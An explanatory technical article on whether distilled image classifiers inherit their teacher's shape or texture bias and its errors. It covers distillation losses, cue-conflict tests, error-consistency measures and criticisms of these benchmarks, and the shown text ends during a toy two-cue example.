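# Whether distilled image classifiers inherit their teacher's shape or texture bias and its errors

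## Distillation, shape and texture: the question and its background

Knowledge distillation trains one neural network, the student, to match the outputs or internal features of another, the teacher. The student is usually smaller, and engineers use distillation to get much of a large network's accuracy from one that needs less compute to run. But two image classifiers can reach the same accuracy by relying on different parts of the picture.

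When a picture of a cat is repainted so that the outline stays but elephant skin replaces the fur, some classifiers label it "cat", following the shape. Most standard convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image, label it "elephant", following the texture. Suppose that a teacher labels it "cat", and that a student learns from this teacher on ordinary photographs only. Shape and texture always agree in those photographs, so the student can classify them correctly using either cue. Will it label the repainted cat "cat" or "elephant"? A related question is whether the student misclassifies the same ordinary photographs as the teacher, or makes about as many mistakes on different ones.

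### How a student learns from a teacher

A classifier computes one number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. Ordinary training compares these probabilities only with the true label. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) gave distillation its name and its usual form in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They observed that the probabilities a trained network assigns to wrong answers also carry information. For example, a network may give a picture of a BMW only a tiny probability of being a garbage truck, but that probability is still many times larger than the probability of its being a carrot. The full set of class probabilities for an image is called its soft label.

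In a confident network the small probabilities lie so close to zero that they hardly affect training. Hinton and colleagues therefore divide every logit $z_i$ by a number $T$, the temperature, before applying the softmax:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

For three classes with logits 8, 4 and 0, the probabilities at $T=1$ are about 0.98, 0.02 and 0.0003. At $T=4$ they are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the difference between the two wrong classes is large enough for a student to learn from.

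For each training image the teacher, whose weights stay fixed, computes its logits $z_t$, and the student computes its own, $z_s$. The training procedure then adjusts the student's weights to reduce a loss with two terms. Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022), in *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*, who later tested shape bias directly, write it in this way (with $T$ here for their temperature symbol):

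$$L = \gamma L_{\text{label}} + \alpha L_{\text{teacher}}$$

$$L_{\text{label}} = -\sum_j y_j \log \sigma_j(z_s), \qquad L_{\text{teacher}} = -T^2 \sum_j \sigma_j(z_t/T)\,\log \sigma_j(z_s/T)$$

Here $y_j$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, and $\sigma_j$ is the softmax probability of class $j$. The label term falls as the student grows more confident of the true class, and the teacher term falls as the student's soft label approaches the teacher's. The teacher term is a cross-entropy, which differs from the KL divergence, the usual measure of mismatch between two distributions, only by an amount that the student cannot change, so minimising one minimises the other. The factor $T^2$ compensates for gradients that shrink as $1/T^2$. Without it, changing the temperature would also change the balance between the two terms. Hinton and colleagues showed that at high temperatures, for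 logits that average zero, the procedure is equivalent to minimising the squared difference between the two sets of logits, so "logit matching" is a fair name for the whole method.

The weights $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ vary with the pair of networks. Ojha and colleagues used a temperature of 4 in all their ImageNet experiments. For a ResNet-50 teacher and a ResNet-18 student (two sizes of one convolutional design), they set both weights to 0.5. For a transformer teacher and the same student, they set $\gamma$ to 1.0 and $\alpha$ to 0.2. If a student fails to resemble its teacher, part of the reason may be that the loss gave the teacher little weight.

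Feature matching works further inside the network. Romero, Ballas and colleagues (2014), in *FitNets*, took the activations of a middle layer of the teacher, which they called a hint, and trained a middle layer of the student to predict them. The student's layer is usually narrower, so a small extra network $r$, the regressor, maps its features $f_s$ to the size of the teacher's features $f_t$:

$$L_{\text{Hint}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert f_t - r(f_s)\rVert^2$$

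Romero and colleagues first trained the lower half of the student this way, then trained the whole student by logit matching. Ojha and colleagues instead add the Hint loss to the label term and train the whole student at once. In their version, the teacher constrains the student only up to the chosen layer, and the layers above it can use the matched features differently.

Contrastive distillation comes from Tian, Krishnan and Isola (2019), in *Contrastive Representation Distillation*. Their complaint about logit matching was that its loss treats the classes as independent of one another and so misses structure in the teacher's representation. Their alternative compares the networks' features just before the output layer. For an image $x$, the student's features $s(x)$ should resemble the teacher's features $t(x)$ for the same image, and should not resemble the teacher's features $t(y_j)$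 for images of other classes:

$$L_{\text{CRD}} = -\log h(s(x),t(x)) - \sum_{j=1}^{N} \log\bigl(1-h(s(x),t(y_j))\bigr)$$

The function $h$ takes values between 0 and 1 and increases with the dot product of its two arguments. Ojha and colleagues used 16,384 contrasting images for each training image.

None of these losses contains a term for shape or texture. The student receives the teacher's responses to photographs, so it can inherit a preference for shape only through those responses.

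### Images that set shape against texture

The repainted cat comes from Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. Many researchers had assumed that convolutional networks build up object shapes from edges, layer by layer, but scattered findings pointed to texture. When tested on sketches and silhouettes, the networks did far worse than people, but a network trained on photographs may fail on a line drawing simply because it has never seen one. Geirhos and colleagues therefore wanted images with roughly natural statistics in which shape and texture indicate different classes.

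They made them by style transfer, a technique that Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015) introduced in *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style*. It needs a content image (the cat), a style image (the elephant skin) and a convolutional network that already recognises objects. The procedure starts from random noise and changes the pixels step by step to reduce a weighted sum of two mismatches. The content mismatch is the squared difference between the new image and the cat in the activations of a fairly high layer. The style mismatch uses the Gram matrix of several layers,

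$$G_{ij} = \sum_k F_{ik}F_{jk}$$

where $F_{ik}$ is the response of filter $i$ at position $k$. Because the sum runs over all positions, the matrix records which features occur together and discards where they occur, which is close to what one means by texture. The result has the cat's layout and the elephant's surface. The separation is imperfect, as Gatys and colleagues acknowledged: usually no image satisfies both demands exactly.

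Geirhos and colleagues used 16 everyday categories, such as cat, elephant, bottle, clock and truck. They collected 160 pictures of objects on white backgrounds and 48 of textures, keeping only those that all four of their test networks classified correctly. For man-made things, a "texture" was a crowd of the same object, such as many bottles side by side. From the 7,680 pairings of object and texture, they made 1,280 cue-conflict images, five for each combination of shape category and texture category. They excluded 80 of these from the analysis because the shape and texture came from the same category and so did not conflict. Ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second, followed by a noise pattern, and had a second and a half to click on one of 16 category icons. The instructions favoured neither shape nor texture.

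Shape bias is the fraction of shape answers among all answers that named either the shape or the texture. It was 95.9% for people, 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. For the cat with elephant skin, ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9%, and its next two guesses were a lemur and a black swan. In a control experiment, other participants were told to ignore shape and click on the texture, but they still showed a substantial shape bias. A second control filled plain silhouettes with texture instead of using style transfer. The networks relied less on texture in these images, which suggests that the size of the effect depends partly on how the images are made.

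Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, still use shape biases of 22% for ResNet-50 and 96% for people as reference points. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that the texture cue in these images also contains shape information and that one cue is often much stronger than the other. When they let ImageNet-trained convolutional networks choose among all their classes, the answers matched the shape on only 4% of the images and the texture on 21%. With so few usable answers, the resulting shape bias is less precise than its decimal places suggest.

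### Changing the preference by changing the data

Geirhos and colleagues suspected that the networks favoured texture because texture is enough to classify the images in ImageNet, the labelled photographs on which the networks were trained. To test this, they built Stylized-ImageNet by redrawing each ImageNet photograph once in the style of a painting picked at random from a set of 79,434, keeping the photograph's label. An object's texture then gives no information about its class, but its outline mostly survives.

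Iterative style transfer would have taken far too long for a whole dataset, so the training images were made with a method from *Arbitrary Style Transfer in Real-time with Adaptive Instance Normalization* (Huang and Belongie, 2017) that is nearly three orders of magnitude faster. It rescales the features of the photograph so that their mean and variance match those of the painting. Because the cue-conflict test images were made with a different technique, this choice also meant that a network could not do well on the test merely by learning the quirks of the technique used in training.

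A ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet had a shape bias of 81%, against 22% for the same architecture trained on the original photographs. Local texture was of little use for classifying the stylized images. Networks restricted to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, which are too small to show an object's outline, had a top-five accuracy of 70.0% on ordinary ImageNet images but only 10.0% on stylized ones.

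The stylized network's preference came with lower accuracy on ordinary photographs, where its first guess was right 60.2% of the time, against 76.1% for the standard ResNet-50. Training on both datasets together raised this to 74.6%, and further training on photographs raised it to 76.7%. Ojha and colleagues measured about 70% for a ResNet-18 trained without a teacher, so a teacher trained only on stylized images is worse at the student's task than the student would be alone, which is a problem for distillation.

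### Two sources of shape-biased teachers

A stylized teacher's shape preference comes from its training images, since its architecture is the ordinary ResNet-50. Other changes to the training images can have a similar effect. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) describes training that imitates how human vision develops from infancy onwards, with each pass through the data representing two months. A strong shape bias appeared early, at a stage corresponding to about 20 months of age, and persisted.

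The other common choice of teacher is a vision transformer, which needs no altered images. A transformer cuts the picture into patches and relates them by attention, so even an early layer can connect an ear with a tail, whereas a convolutional layer combines only neighbouring pixels. In *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) found that a transformer with 22 million parameters, trained on ImageNet, had a higher shape bias than a ResNet-50 with 23 million. They attributed this to attention's reach across the image. In *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?*, Tuli, Dasgupta and colleagues (2021) pre-trained both kinds of network on the same data and again found the transformers more shape-biased.

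Architecture is probably only part of the explanation. Transformers usually train with heavy data augmentation (random distortions of the training images). When Tuli and colleagues fine-tuned both kinds of network on blurred, noisy and recoloured pictures, the shape bias of both rose. More recent comparisons also show a smaller gap. In *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition for Image Classification* (2025), the convolutional network ResNet-18 has a shape bias of 0.143, but the more modern ConvNeXt reaches 0.348 and ResNeXt-101, also convolutional, reaches 0.430, compared with 0.363 for the transformer Swin. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) reports that convolutional networks and transformers trained only on ImageNet did not differ significantly in accuracy on fragmented object outlines (32.5% and 31.2%).

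A ResNet-50 trained on stylized images can pass its shape preference to a ResNet-18, which processes images in much the same way. A convolutional student of a transformer, however, has to reproduce without attention whatever part of the teacher's preference comes from attention.

### Possible outcomes, and the student trained alone

A distilled student whose accuracy comes close to its teacher's may have inherited both the teacher's cue preference and its errors. It would then label the repainted cat "cat" and misclassify the same photographs as its teacher. It may also have inherited neither. Soft labels can help a student just by discouraging overconfidence, and a student that gains accuracy this way could keep relying on texture and make different mistakes from its teacher's.

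It is just as possible that a student inherits only its teacher's cue preference or only its errors, because the two can change separately. Fine-tuning on distorted pictures raised the shape bias of Tuli and colleagues' ResNet but made its errors less like those of people, who rely on shape. A student might therefore learn to follow outlines and still fail on different photographs from its teacher. It might also share the teacher's errors on cluttered or badly labelled photographs, where neither shape nor texture determines the answer, and still label the repainted cat "elephant", going by its texture.

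Accuracy does not distinguish these cases. If teacher and student each misclassify 25 of the same 100 images, they may share all 25 errors or none, and they would share about six by chance. Error consistency, written κ, measures the overlap beyond chance.

Even a large overlap between teacher and student is weak evidence of inheritance, because networks trained on the same photographs resemble each other even when neither taught the other. Ojha and colleagues found that a teacher and a student trained without it gave the same label to at least 75% of ordinary test images. Testing for inheritance therefore requires an independent student, a network of the same design as the distilled one, trained on the same images without a teacher. Inheritance is the difference between the distilled and independent students. If a distilled ResNet-18 has a shape bias of 0.21 and the independent ResNet-18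 also scores 0.21, which is roughly what Ojha and colleagues measured, the distilled network has not inherited its shape bias from the teacher. Both scores must come from the same study, since the 2025 cue-decomposition work reports 0.143 for the same architecture.

Comparing a distilled student with an independent one does not rule out that soft labels might shift a student's biases in some general way, whatever the teacher's biases are. Ojha and colleagues checked for this when they tested whether a student inherits its teacher's invariance to changes of hue and brightness. They distilled a second student from a teacher without that invariance, and trained a third on soft labels made from the true label plus random noise. Neither matched the student of the colour-invariant teacher. Their main control, the independent student, still has a small flaw. On ImageNet, the independent students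 trained for 90 passes through the data and the distilled ones for 100, and each result averages only two runs, so a gap of a point or two in shape bias between them could be noise.

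## How cue preference and shared errors are measured

### The shape-bias ratio

If a network names the shape class on $n_s$ cue-conflict images and the texture class on $n_t$, its shape bias is

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_s}{n_s+n_t}$$

Shape bias counts only the images on which a network names either the shape or the texture. If a network classifies 1,200 cue-conflict images and names the shape on 300, the texture on 500 and something else on 400, its shape bias is 300/800, or 0.375. A network that names the shape on 30 images, the texture on 50 and something else on the other 1,120 also scores 0.375, although it named neither cue on 93% of the images. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* that a network could even reach a high shape bias by getting a few shapes right and giving nonsense answers for all the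 other images.

The two scores of 0.375 also differ in precision. Treating the images as independent gives a 95% interval of about ±0.03 for the first network and ±0.11 for the second. The true intervals are probably wider, because the images come from only 160 objects and 48 textures.

A worse problem for measuring inheritance is that the ratio can rise even when the network recognises no more shapes. If an independent student names 250 shapes and 750 textures, its shape bias is 0.25. If the distilled student names 250 shapes and 500 textures, its shape bias is 0.33, which is higher only because it names fewer textures. Kim and colleagues observed a similar pattern when they compressed ResNets by reducing the precision of their stored numbers in steps from 32 bits to 2. Accuracy on ordinary images fell while shape bias on the cue-conflict images rose. A distilled student might show the same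 pattern merely because it is a poor classifier, so testing for inheritance requires the separate shape and texture rates, $n_s/1200$ and $n_t/1200$, as well as the ratio.

Shape bias also depends on how sharp the input image is. Wolff and colleagues tested a large transformer trained on captioned images, with a shape bias of 0.60, on blurred images without changing the network. Its shape bias rose as the blur increased, since blurring removes fine texture and leaves outlines. A teacher and a student that use different input resolutions may therefore differ in shape bias for reasons unrelated to what either has learned.

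### The share of the gap that a student closes

Raw differences in shape bias are hard to compare across teachers, because some teachers are much further from the student than others. A convenient summary is the fraction of the gap that distillation closes. With $D$ for the distilled student's score, $I$ for the independent student's and $T$ for the teacher's,

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{D-I}{T-I}$$

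A value of 0 means that the distilled student is no closer to the teacher's score than the independent student is, and 1 means that it matches the teacher's score. If the teacher's shape bias is 0.81, the independent student's 0.21 and the distilled student's 0.30, distillation has closed 15% of the gap. The fraction can exceed 1, and it can fall below 0 if distillation moves the student's score away from the teacher's.

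The fraction of the gap closed becomes useless when the teacher and independent student score nearly the same. With $T=0.25$, $I=0.21$ and $D=0.23$, the distilled student has closed half the gap, but an error of 0.02 in $D$ would change that fraction to 0 or 1, depending on its direction. For such teachers, the three raw scores are more informative.

### Error consistency

The standard measure of shared errors comes from *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020), which adapts Cohen's kappa, a statistic social scientists use to compare two people's answers to the same questionnaire. The measure counts each classifier's answer only as right or wrong. The observed overlap $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the fraction of images on which both classifiers are right or both are wrong.

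This number is high for any two accurate classifiers, so one needs to know how high it would be by chance. Let the accuracies be $p_1$ and $p_2$, and suppose that each classifier's errors fall on images without regard to the other's. Both are then right with probability $p_1p_2$ and both wrong with probability $(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$, which gives the expected overlap:

$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

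Two classifiers with 90% accuracy overlap on 82% of images by chance, and two with 50% accuracy on half. Error consistency is the overlap beyond chance, divided by the most that was available beyond chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

If a teacher is right on 70 of 100 images and a student is right on 60, the overlap expected by chance is 0.42 + 0.12 = 0.54. If both are right on 50 images and both wrong on 20, the observed overlap is 0.70, and κ is 0.16/0.46, or about 0.35. A κ of 0 means no more overlap than chance, and a negative κ means the student is right more often on images the teacher gets wrong than on those the teacher gets right.

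*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) offers an interpretation of κ that suits distillation well. Under this interpretation, the student copies the teacher's outcome, right or wrong, on some share of the images and is right or wrong independently of the teacher on the rest. κ is exactly the share copied when the two accuracies are equal. Otherwise, it is that share multiplied by a factor that depends on the two accuracies. In the example, a κ of 0.35 corresponds to a share of 0.38. The copying is only a model, and two networks that find the same blurry photographs hard will also look as if one had copied the other.

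A difference in accuracy also limits how high κ can be. If one classifier is right on 70 of 100 images and another on 60, they must disagree on at least 10, so their overlap cannot exceed 0.90 and their κ cannot exceed 0.78. If either classifier makes no errors, κ is 0 regardless of the other's accuracy. Klein and colleagues therefore advise against interpreting κ without the two accuracies, since a student that is much weaker than its teacher can have a low κ because of the accuracy gap alone.

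### How alike networks are when neither taught the other

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann applied the measure to sixteen standard convolutional networks trained on ImageNet and to the ten people who had classified the cue-conflict images, edge drawings and silhouettes in the 2018 texture study. On all three kinds of image, pairs of networks were more consistent with each other than pairs of people were. Networks of the same family had higher values on average, but the highest κ, 0.793, was between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, which differ in design and depth.

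They also tested CORnet-S, a network with feedback connections that its designers modelled on the primate visual system. On the cue-conflict images, its κ with an ordinary ResNet-50 was 0.711. Each network named the correct shape on 18% of the images, so by chance they would both be right or both be wrong on about 70% of them. The actual figure was about 91%. Pairs of people had an average κ of 0.331 on the same images, while κ between ResNet-50 and people was only 0.068.

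None of these networks had been another's teacher, so even a κ of 0.7 between a distilled student and its teacher may reflect no inheritance. One can also express the distilled student's gain over the independent student as a share of the gap between the independent student and the teacher, $(\kappa_D-\kappa_I)/(1-\kappa_I)$, where $\kappa_D$ and $\kappa_I$ are the distilled and independent students' κ with the teacher. The teacher's own value is 1 because it is perfectly consistent with itself. If the independent student has a κ of 0.7 and the distilled student has 0.76, the distilled student closes a fifth of the gap.

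Consistency between networks and people was low in 2020 but has since risen in some tests. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) reports that it often improved when networks trained on ten to a thousand times more images. *LAION-C* (2025) gives values between 0.15 and 0.45 on a newer set of distorted images, and Wolff and colleagues raised a network's consistency from 0.28 to 0.37 on an established benchmark by blurring the test images. On a task about how people group visual elements, *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) reports 0.54 to 0.59 for the strongest models, above the average of 0.489 for pairs of people. These figures come from different images, so they do not form a single trend. They also do not change the values for consistency between networks, which matter for distillation.

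### What κ leaves out

A cue-conflict image has no true answer, but measuring shared errors requires one. Researchers, including Gavrikov and colleagues, conventionally count the shape class as correct and every other answer as an error. If one network labels a cat with elephant skin "elephant" and another labels it "truck", both are wrong, so they count as consistent.

Under this convention, κ depends partly on shape bias. The ten people in the 2020 comparison named the shape on 77.5% of the images on average, and ResNet-50 did so on 18%. With accuracies so far apart, the overlap cannot exceed 0.405, and 0.324 is expected by chance, so the largest possible κ is about 0.12. The reported κ of 0.068 is more than half that maximum, so the apparent near-total lack of shared errors largely reflects how seldom ResNet-50 names the shape. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann also compared four networks with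 shape biases of 20.5%, 21.4%, 34.7% and 81.4%. Their κ with people rose with shape bias, from 0.066 and 0.068 to 0.098 and 0.195.

A distilled student that names more shapes will usually become more consistent with a shape-biased teacher on these images as a result, so the added consistency is not separate evidence of inheritance. Consistency measured on other images can be low even when shape bias is high. *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023) found a shape bias of 99% for Imagen, an image generator used as a classifier, which is higher than the human average. Wolff and colleagues report that its κ with people was only 0.31 over a benchmark that includes many kinds of distorted image.

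Even when an image has a true answer, κ does not depend on which wrong answer a classifier gives. In *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems*, Xu, Bikakis and colleagues (2024) give the example of two equally accurate systems, one that mistakes bears for cats and one that mistakes bears for books. They propose misclassification agreement, which is Cohen's kappa computed on the labels given to images that both systems get wrong. The teacher and student in the earlier example were both wrong on 20 images. If they gave the same wrong label on 12 of these, and 2 matches were expected by chance, misclassification agreement is (0.6 − 0.1)/(1 − 0.1), or 0.56.

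This is a stricter test of copying, but it rests on few images when both networks are accurate. Its chance correction also uses each label's overall frequency, although a particular photograph of a husky may have only one or two plausible wrong labels for any network. The independent student is as necessary here as for κ. A second measure from Xu and colleagues compares, class by class, how each system's errors are distributed over the wrong labels. The two systems need not have classified the same images, but for that reason the measure cannot show that a student repeats a particular mistake.

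Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, go further and use the probabilities. They developed their measure, CAPA, for language models answering multiple-choice questions, and give an extension to classification. In place of the observed overlap they put the probability that the two models would give the same answer if each drew its answer at random from its own distribution:

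$$c^{p}_{\text{obs}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\sum_{k} p_1(k\mid x)\,p_2(k\mid x)$$

For multiple-choice questions, the chance level is the agreement expected from two independent models that each give the correct option their average probability and spread the rest evenly over the wrong options. The final formula has the same form as κ. Goel and colleagues motivate the use of probabilities instead of top answers with an example in which two models give the first of two options probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51. Their top answers disagree completely even though their probabilities are almost the same.

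CAPA has two limitations as a measure for distillation. Logit matching trains the student to reproduce the teacher's probabilities, so the student's score partly reflects how well the training loss was minimised, which is already known. The score also depends on confidence. Two identical models that always give 0.6 to one option and 0.4 to the other have an observed overlap of only 0.52, and a student with soft outputs can look unlike its teacher even when it ranks every class in the same order.

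| Measure | What counts as a match | Corrected for chance | Distinguishes wrong labels | Uses probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Same label, right or wrong | No | Yes | No |
| Error consistency (κ) | Both right or both wrong | Yes | No | No |
| Misclassification agreement | Same wrong label, among shared errors | Yes | Yes | No |
| CAPA | Same answer when drawn from the probabilities | Yes | Yes | Yes |

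*Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) uses both κ and misclassification agreement, and the two measures do not always lead to the same conclusion. On moderately distorted images, several networks had nearly as much misclassification agreement with people as people had with each other, but their κ with people was lower than the κ between people. These networks failed on somewhat different images from people, but when both failed on the same image, they often gave the same wrong answer. The same could be true of a distilled student and its teacher, and κ alone would not show it.

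### How precise κ is

Until recently, most studies reported κ without a margin of error. Klein and colleagues estimated one by bootstrapping. They draw images at random from the test set, with replacement, until the sample is as large as the original set, then recompute κ. They repeat this many times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. In simulations with a true κ of 0.5, the interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 images. When they reanalysed a well-known comparison of 52 networks with people, every network's interval overlapped those of its neighbours in the ranking. The reanalysis still supported the broad finding that people resemble each other more than networks resemble people.

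They recommend at least 1,000 images and an accuracy of around 75%, and no higher than 90%, because above that a handful of errors determines the result. If the width of the confidence interval is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of images, as it usually is, it would be about 0.12 for 1,200 cue-conflict images and about 0.02 for the 50,000 photographs of the ImageNet validation set. Differences of a few hundredths between a distilled and an independent student are therefore detectable on ordinary photographs but mostly not on cue-conflict images, though bootstrapping the difference itself, with the same images for both students, would help.

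The bootstrap captures only the uncertainty that comes from the choice of images. A student trained from different random initial weights would make somewhat different errors, and measuring that variation requires training several students of each kind.

### Objections to the cue-conflict images

The style-transfer procedure spreads texture over the whole picture, including the background, while the shape fills only part of it. Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, tested how much this matters by fading the background to white. In their procedure, borrowed from studies of children, a network receives an anchor image, a second image with the same shape and a third with the same texture. Its "choice" is whichever of the other two images has features closer to the anchor's, measured just before the output layer.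 With the original backgrounds, an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 chose the shape in about 2% of trials. With white backgrounds, it chose the shape slightly more than half the time, and a vision transformer did so in 70 to 80% of trials.

An untrained ResNet-50 also scored as strongly shape-biased, which suggests that the procedure rewards pixel overlap. But when Tartaglini and colleagues moved the objects to random positions, the models still chose shape more often than chance, and fading the background produced a similar pattern under the original classification procedure. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) reports that ResNet-50's preference for texture rises linearly as the background is restored. Whether ResNet-50 counts as "texture-biased" therefore depends on how much texture the test images contain. This affects comparisons between a distilled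 student and one trained independently less, because both are tested on images with the same excess of texture.

Another criticism is that the cues may not be recognisable in the blended images. The four test networks recognised the source pictures, but this does not guarantee that the cues survive blending, and Geirhos and colleagues acknowledged that many of the blended images seemed hard for both people and networks. Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both cues in the blended images. They named the shape correctly 78% of the time but the texture only 42% of the time, and they agreed poorly with one another on texture. If people cannot recognise the texture, their high shape bias arises partly because shape is the only cue they can use.

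Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, give another reason to doubt the human scores: the icons that participants clicked on were silhouettes, which may have drawn their attention to shape. This would affect the human reference point but not a comparison between two students.

Their main objection is that a network may follow the more conspicuous of two conflicting cues yet depend on the other when it classifies ordinary pictures. They instead took 50 photographs in each of 16 categories, removed one cue at a time, and measured how much accuracy remained. They disrupted global shape by cutting each picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the pieces, and local shape by doing the same with a 6 by 6 grid. They suppressed texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to greyscale.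 Twenty people did the same task. The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures divided by accuracy on the originals.

| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

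The basic ResNet-50 lost a fifth of its accuracy without fine texture and almost three quarters when small pieces of the image were out of place. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape, such as an ear or a wheel. The modern training recipe removed much of this dependence without changing the architecture, and gave ResNet-50 nearly the same profile as the transformer. Distillation studies therefore cannot assume that a transformer teacher uses different cues from a convolutional student.

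The conclusion about texture is less secure than it looks in the table, because the alterations are not equally strong. Burgert and colleagues found that smoothing left about 52% of the texture signal in place, while shuffling on the 6 by 6 grid left only about 18% of the shape signal. A network would therefore have to rely very heavily on texture to lose as much from smoothing as from shuffling. Shuffling also creates artificial straight edges where the pieces meet, and Burgert and colleagues concede that such artefacts may affect the networks independently of shape. Their experiment shows that a network with a low shape bias can still rely heavily on some kinds of shape, but it does not establish that texture matters little.

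Kim and colleagues accept much of the criticism of cue conflict but reject suppression as the remedy, and built a replacement, REFINED-BIAS, that shows the two cues in separate images. Shape images are white contours on black, drawn from ten classes with distinctive shapes, and texture images are rearranged patches from the inside of an object, drawn from ten classes with distinctive textures. The score for each cue is the average of $1/r$, where $r$ is the rank of the correct label among all the labels the network can assign. Ranks of 1, 2 and 4 on three images give (1 + 0.5 + 0.25)/3, or 0.58. Because each cue has its own score, a network that gets worse at texture no longer appears to get better at shape. The baseline ResNet-50 has no clear preference by this measure (0.49 for texture), but its texture preference is 0.77 by cue conflict.

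To validate the test, Kim and colleagues checked whether 32 versions of ResNet-50 scored as more shape-preferring when trained with shape-promoting methods. All four groups of such methods did on REFINED-BIAS, but only two did on the cue-conflict images. The tests of Tartaglini and of Burgert also missed some of the expected shifts. This is decent evidence for REFINED-BIAS, though the expectations were Kim and colleagues' own, and the group trained directly on images with altered texture contained just three networks. Because REFINED-BIAS puts the cues in separate images, it measures how well a network can use each cue alone, not which one it uses when they conflict. A student might acquire its teacher's ability to recognize outlines but still rely on fur whenever it is visible, and cue-conflict images, despite their faults, do test for that.

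### Stylized networks and stylized tests

The stylized ResNet-50's shape bias of 81% was measured with a test that, like its training data, uses style transfer, though with a different technique. In *Does resistance to style-transfer equal Shape Bias?*, Wen, Li and Lee (2023) doubted that the change of technique rules out an advantage from familiarity, so they devised a test without stylized images. It shows an original photograph next to two versions that keep its textures and many local details but scramble its overall shape. The task is to pick the odd one out. A network's choice is the image whose final-layer features lie furthest from those of the other two.

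People chose correctly 85.5% of the time and an ordinary ResNet-50 69.4%. A ResNet-50 trained on stylized images did no better than the ordinary one. Transformers had no clear advantage, with three sizes of ViT scoring 70.9%, 54.8% and 68.5%, in an order unrelated to their shape biases of 38%, 43% and 54%. Wen and colleagues conclude that stylized training teaches a network to disregard style and use local shapes, not the overall outline. The test is limited because a network's features may register a scrambled outline that its final classification does not use, or the reverse. Even so, the results are a good reason not to treat a stylized teacher's 81% shape bias as a measure of how closely it matches people in recognizing whole objects.

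A student distilled on ordinary photographs never sees a stylized picture, so it cannot benefit from familiarity with them. If part of the teacher's 81% comes from that familiarity, the gap between the teacher and the independent student is inflated, and the fraction closed understates what the distilled student inherited. For a student distilled on stylized pictures, the fraction may overstate what it inherited, because the student may score well through its own training images, with no help from the teacher's labels.

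### From 1,000 classes to 16

ImageNet networks choose among 1,000 classes, many of them breeds or species, but the cue-conflict test has only 16 categories, and studies handle this mismatch in different ways. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann average the probabilities of all the classes in a category and ignore classes that belong to none of the 16 categories. The score for "elephant", for example, is the mean of the scores for Indian and African elephant. Burgert and colleagues add the probabilities instead and count an answer as correct only if the sum exceeds 0.5, although they report nearly identical results when they choose the category with the largest sum. Kim and colleagues let the network choose among all its classes.

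The choice can change the answer. Suppose a network assigns a total probability of 0.50 to a hundred breeds of dog and 0.30 to two kinds of elephant. Summing gives "dog". Averaging gives "elephant", because the mean is 0.15 for elephant and 0.005 for dog. A threshold of more than 0.5 gives no valid answer. If the answer is the most probable of all 1,000 classes, it could be a lemur, and the image would then be excluded from the shape-bias ratio.

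Restricting the choice of classes has a large effect on real networks. Kim and colleagues found average rates of 4% for shape and 21% for texture when the networks could choose among all classes, and 20% and 30% when they could choose only among the preselected ones. Shape's share of the combined rate therefore rises from 0.16 to 0.40 for the same networks and pictures. This difference is larger than most effects that a distillation study could hope to find, so a teacher's shape bias from one paper cannot be used in place of a missing measurement in another.

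## Why a teacher's labels may or may not carry its cue preference: theory and planted-cue tests

### A teacher and a student with two cues

Suppose that a classifier reduces each photograph to a shape value $s$ and a texture value $t$. Positive values point to a cat and negative values to an elephant. The teacher computes the score

$$3s + t$$

and answers "cat" if the score is positive. The student computes $as + bt$, and training has to find the weights $a$ and $b$ from the teacher's scores.

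If shape and texture always agree in the training photographs, with both values +1 or both −1, a teacher with weights 3 for shape and 1 for texture gives every photograph a score of 4 or −4. A student with weights 1 for shape and 3 for texture produces exactly the same scores, so its loss is as low as it can be. But the two disagree on every cue-conflict image. For a cat repainted with elephant skin, where $s=1$ and $t=-1$, the teacher's score is 2 and the student's is −2.

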